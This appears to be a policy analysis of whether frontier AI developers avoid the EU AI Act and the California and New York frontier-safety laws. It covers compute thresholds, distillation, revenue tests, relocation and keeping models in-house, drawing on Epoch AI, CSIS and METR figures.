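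CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI worked from public sources, so its figures may partly reflect what companies chose to say about their delays. If a company blames a regulation for a delay that would have happened anyway, the data overstate the regulation's effect. This problem affects the finding about the AI Act less, because a company campaigning against the Act has an incentive to blame it for delays.

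Evidence shows that developers have withheld products because of regulation, but it doesn't support the claim that they have done so because of frontier safety rules, at least up to May 2026. GovAI's data end before the Commission could fine anyone under those rules, so they can't show how developers behave now that it can. The later case of Meta's Muse agent is ambiguous. Meta launched it in September 2026, and *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the EU on December 7. Meta gave no public reason for the gap of about three months, which is short compared with the 18 months for its chatbots.

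### How many models fall between the thresholds

Developers have safety duties in the EU for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but the three state laws impose none for these models. Using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen such models and only three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS therefore concluded that the state laws cover only xAI and OpenAI, but Kodama and Chen, writing for METR, also treat Google and Anthropic as covered by California's SB 53.

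An older list from Epoch AI, from about mid-2025, agrees with neither.

| Model | Epoch AI, about mid-2025 | CSIS count, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not on the list | Above 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, marked speculative | Not among the three |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No figure, but probably above 10^25 | Not among the three |

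The mid-2025 figures would put xAI and Anthropic under the state laws and leave OpenAI out.

The lists disagree because developers often don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it, sometimes from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would move GPT-4.5 above 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 below it. The method doesn't work for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because part of their performance comes from extra computation when they answer.

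CSIS and METR also count different things. SB 53 covers a company once it starts training a model above the threshold, but Epoch AI can count only publicly known models. CSIS also treats the $500 million revenue test as a condition for coverage, when the test only triggers the heavier duties.

METR is probably right about Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with SB 53, which suggests it thinks the law applies to it. Google is one of five companies that together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

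SB 53 does not require developers to state a model's training compute, so California can't determine it from published documents. The EU has more information because Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will.

### Staying under a threshold on purpose

If developers were deliberately avoiding the EU threshold, models would probably cluster just below 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list instead has several just above it, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, both at about 1.1 × 10^25. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because most models on the list predate the EU's duties and Epoch AI names another 22 that could be on either side of the threshold.

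Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations by 2026, and about 30 by the start of 2027. CSIS found three in May 2026. One possible explanation for the shortfall is that developers were staying below the threshold to avoid SB 53.

Secrecy probably explains part of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another, technical explanation. Companies were reportedly getting too little improvement from ever larger pretraining runs (the first and usually longest stage of training), and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Developers had started looking for other ways to improve their models before SB 53 existed.

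A technical change can still reduce what the law requires of a developer. If a new flagship model takes less than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report on it, even if it is more capable than the developer's older, larger models.

The claim that leading developers deliberately stay below the state threshold is unsupported, since a weaker model would cost them far more than SB 53's fines. Avoidance is more plausible for a smaller developer near the EU threshold. If it planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations, it could cut the run by just over a tenth and lose very little capability. The model would then not be presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it as doing so.

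### Distilled models, low revenue and Chinese developers

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can produce a capable model with training compute far below both thresholds. Meta has published the weights of a distilled model with 30 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model of that size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Unless the law also counts the compute used for the stronger model, a small distilled model will rarely reach either threshold.

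New York's legislature left its planned rule on distilled models out of the final law. CSIS suggests that legislators realised the rule would miss small, dangerous models that other techniques might also produce. That is a good argument for a broader rule, but New York ended up with no rule on small models.

Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they would do so even if no safety law existed. Distillation is therefore not in itself regulatory arbitrage.

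Developers are even less likely to avoid the rules by keeping their revenue low. A company would have to turn away customers to stay below $500 million, and it can't move sales to a sister company because affiliates' revenue counts. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 has no heavier duties until January 2028, even if it releases a leading model in spring 2027.

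Chinese developers that publish their weights are mostly outside the state laws because their models fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes four Chinese models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI, but none above 10^26. DeepSeek isn't on the list. The most likely explanation is a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

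The AI Act still covers any model with systemic risk that these developers offer in the EU, even if they publish its weights.

The gap in coverage matters for safety even though nobody is exploiting it on purpose. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability, where GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) led the open models. A customer who finds a covered model's safeguards inconvenient may therefore need to wait only about half a year for an uncovered model with similar abilities.

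### Moving the company

Relocation is the form of arbitrage that legislators tend to fear most, but the frontier laws give developers little reason to attempt it.

| Change | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters or charter elsewhere | Law still applies | Law still applies if New Yorkers can use the model | Act still applies if the model is on the EU market |
| Training elsewhere | Law still applies | Same | Same |
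| Staff elsewhere | Law still applies, but some whistleblower protections may not | May free a model that only staff use | No change |
| No sales in the jurisdiction | Law still applies | Law still applies if the company develops or operates the model there | Release duties end |

The California column is based on a literal reading of SB 53. If a court read a territorial limit into the law, a company with no offices, training or customers in the state would have a good argument that it was exempt. But leaving California completely would mean giving up access to the country's largest state economy to avoid fairly small fines.

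Some companies already train models outside California. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Anthropic and Amazon have a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with capital costs of about $35 billion. These sites show that a developer can train models away from its headquarters, but they aren't evidence of arbitrage, because training there doesn't exempt a model from SB 53.

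Companies sometimes move because of a law they dislike. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, citing a state law on what schools tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. That law was unrelated to AI safety, and moving xAI's headquarters to Texas would not exempt the company from SB 53.

Moving staff could matter more than moving the company. Kodama and Chen read SB 53's special whistleblower protections as covering risk staff based in California. If a developer moved its risk assessment team to Texas, those employees might lose the protections while the company's other duties stayed the same. A company with a New York office could keep an unreleased model away from its staff there, which would be much cheaper than closing the office.

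The claim that developers relocate entirely to escape frontier safety rules is unsupported, because they would gain little by doing so. A developer could plausibly reassign a few teams to avoid the rules, but companies reassign teams for many reasons, and outsiders would struggle to identify the real one.

### Keeping a model in-house

A developer can avoid duties that begin at release by never releasing the model. It gives up sales, but it can still use the model to write software or do research, and that use becomes more valuable as models improve.

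A developer that let only its own staff use a model would avoid little in California besides the transparency report, because the state's other main duties also cover such models.

The EU AI Act leaves companies some room to avoid its duties by keeping a model in-house. But Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they can't assume an in-house model falls outside the Act, and Recital 97 supports this warning. According to the recital, the duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and that don't affect people's rights. A model that drafts internal memos would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that runs part of a customer service system probably would not, even if no customer ever deals with it directly.

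The hardest case combines internal use with distillation. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, never sells it, and uses it to teach a small model that falls below the EU threshold and is sold in Europe. The company could argue that the large model is used only internally, while the Commission could reply that it was essential for making the product. If the company won that argument, neither model would fall under Article 55 unless the Commission designated the small one. California would still treat the company as a frontier developer.

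No developer has said that it withheld a model to avoid a reporting or testing duty, though one that did so would have little reason to announce it. Developers do keep strong models back. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, but its stated reason was the model's hacking ability, and the model was shared with outside partners rather than kept in-house.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer is keeping a model in-house to avoid the duties that come with release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, and the public can't tell how much of it produced models that OpenAI then used internally. Avoiding release duties this way is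 therefore plausible, and it would be the easiest of these methods to hide.
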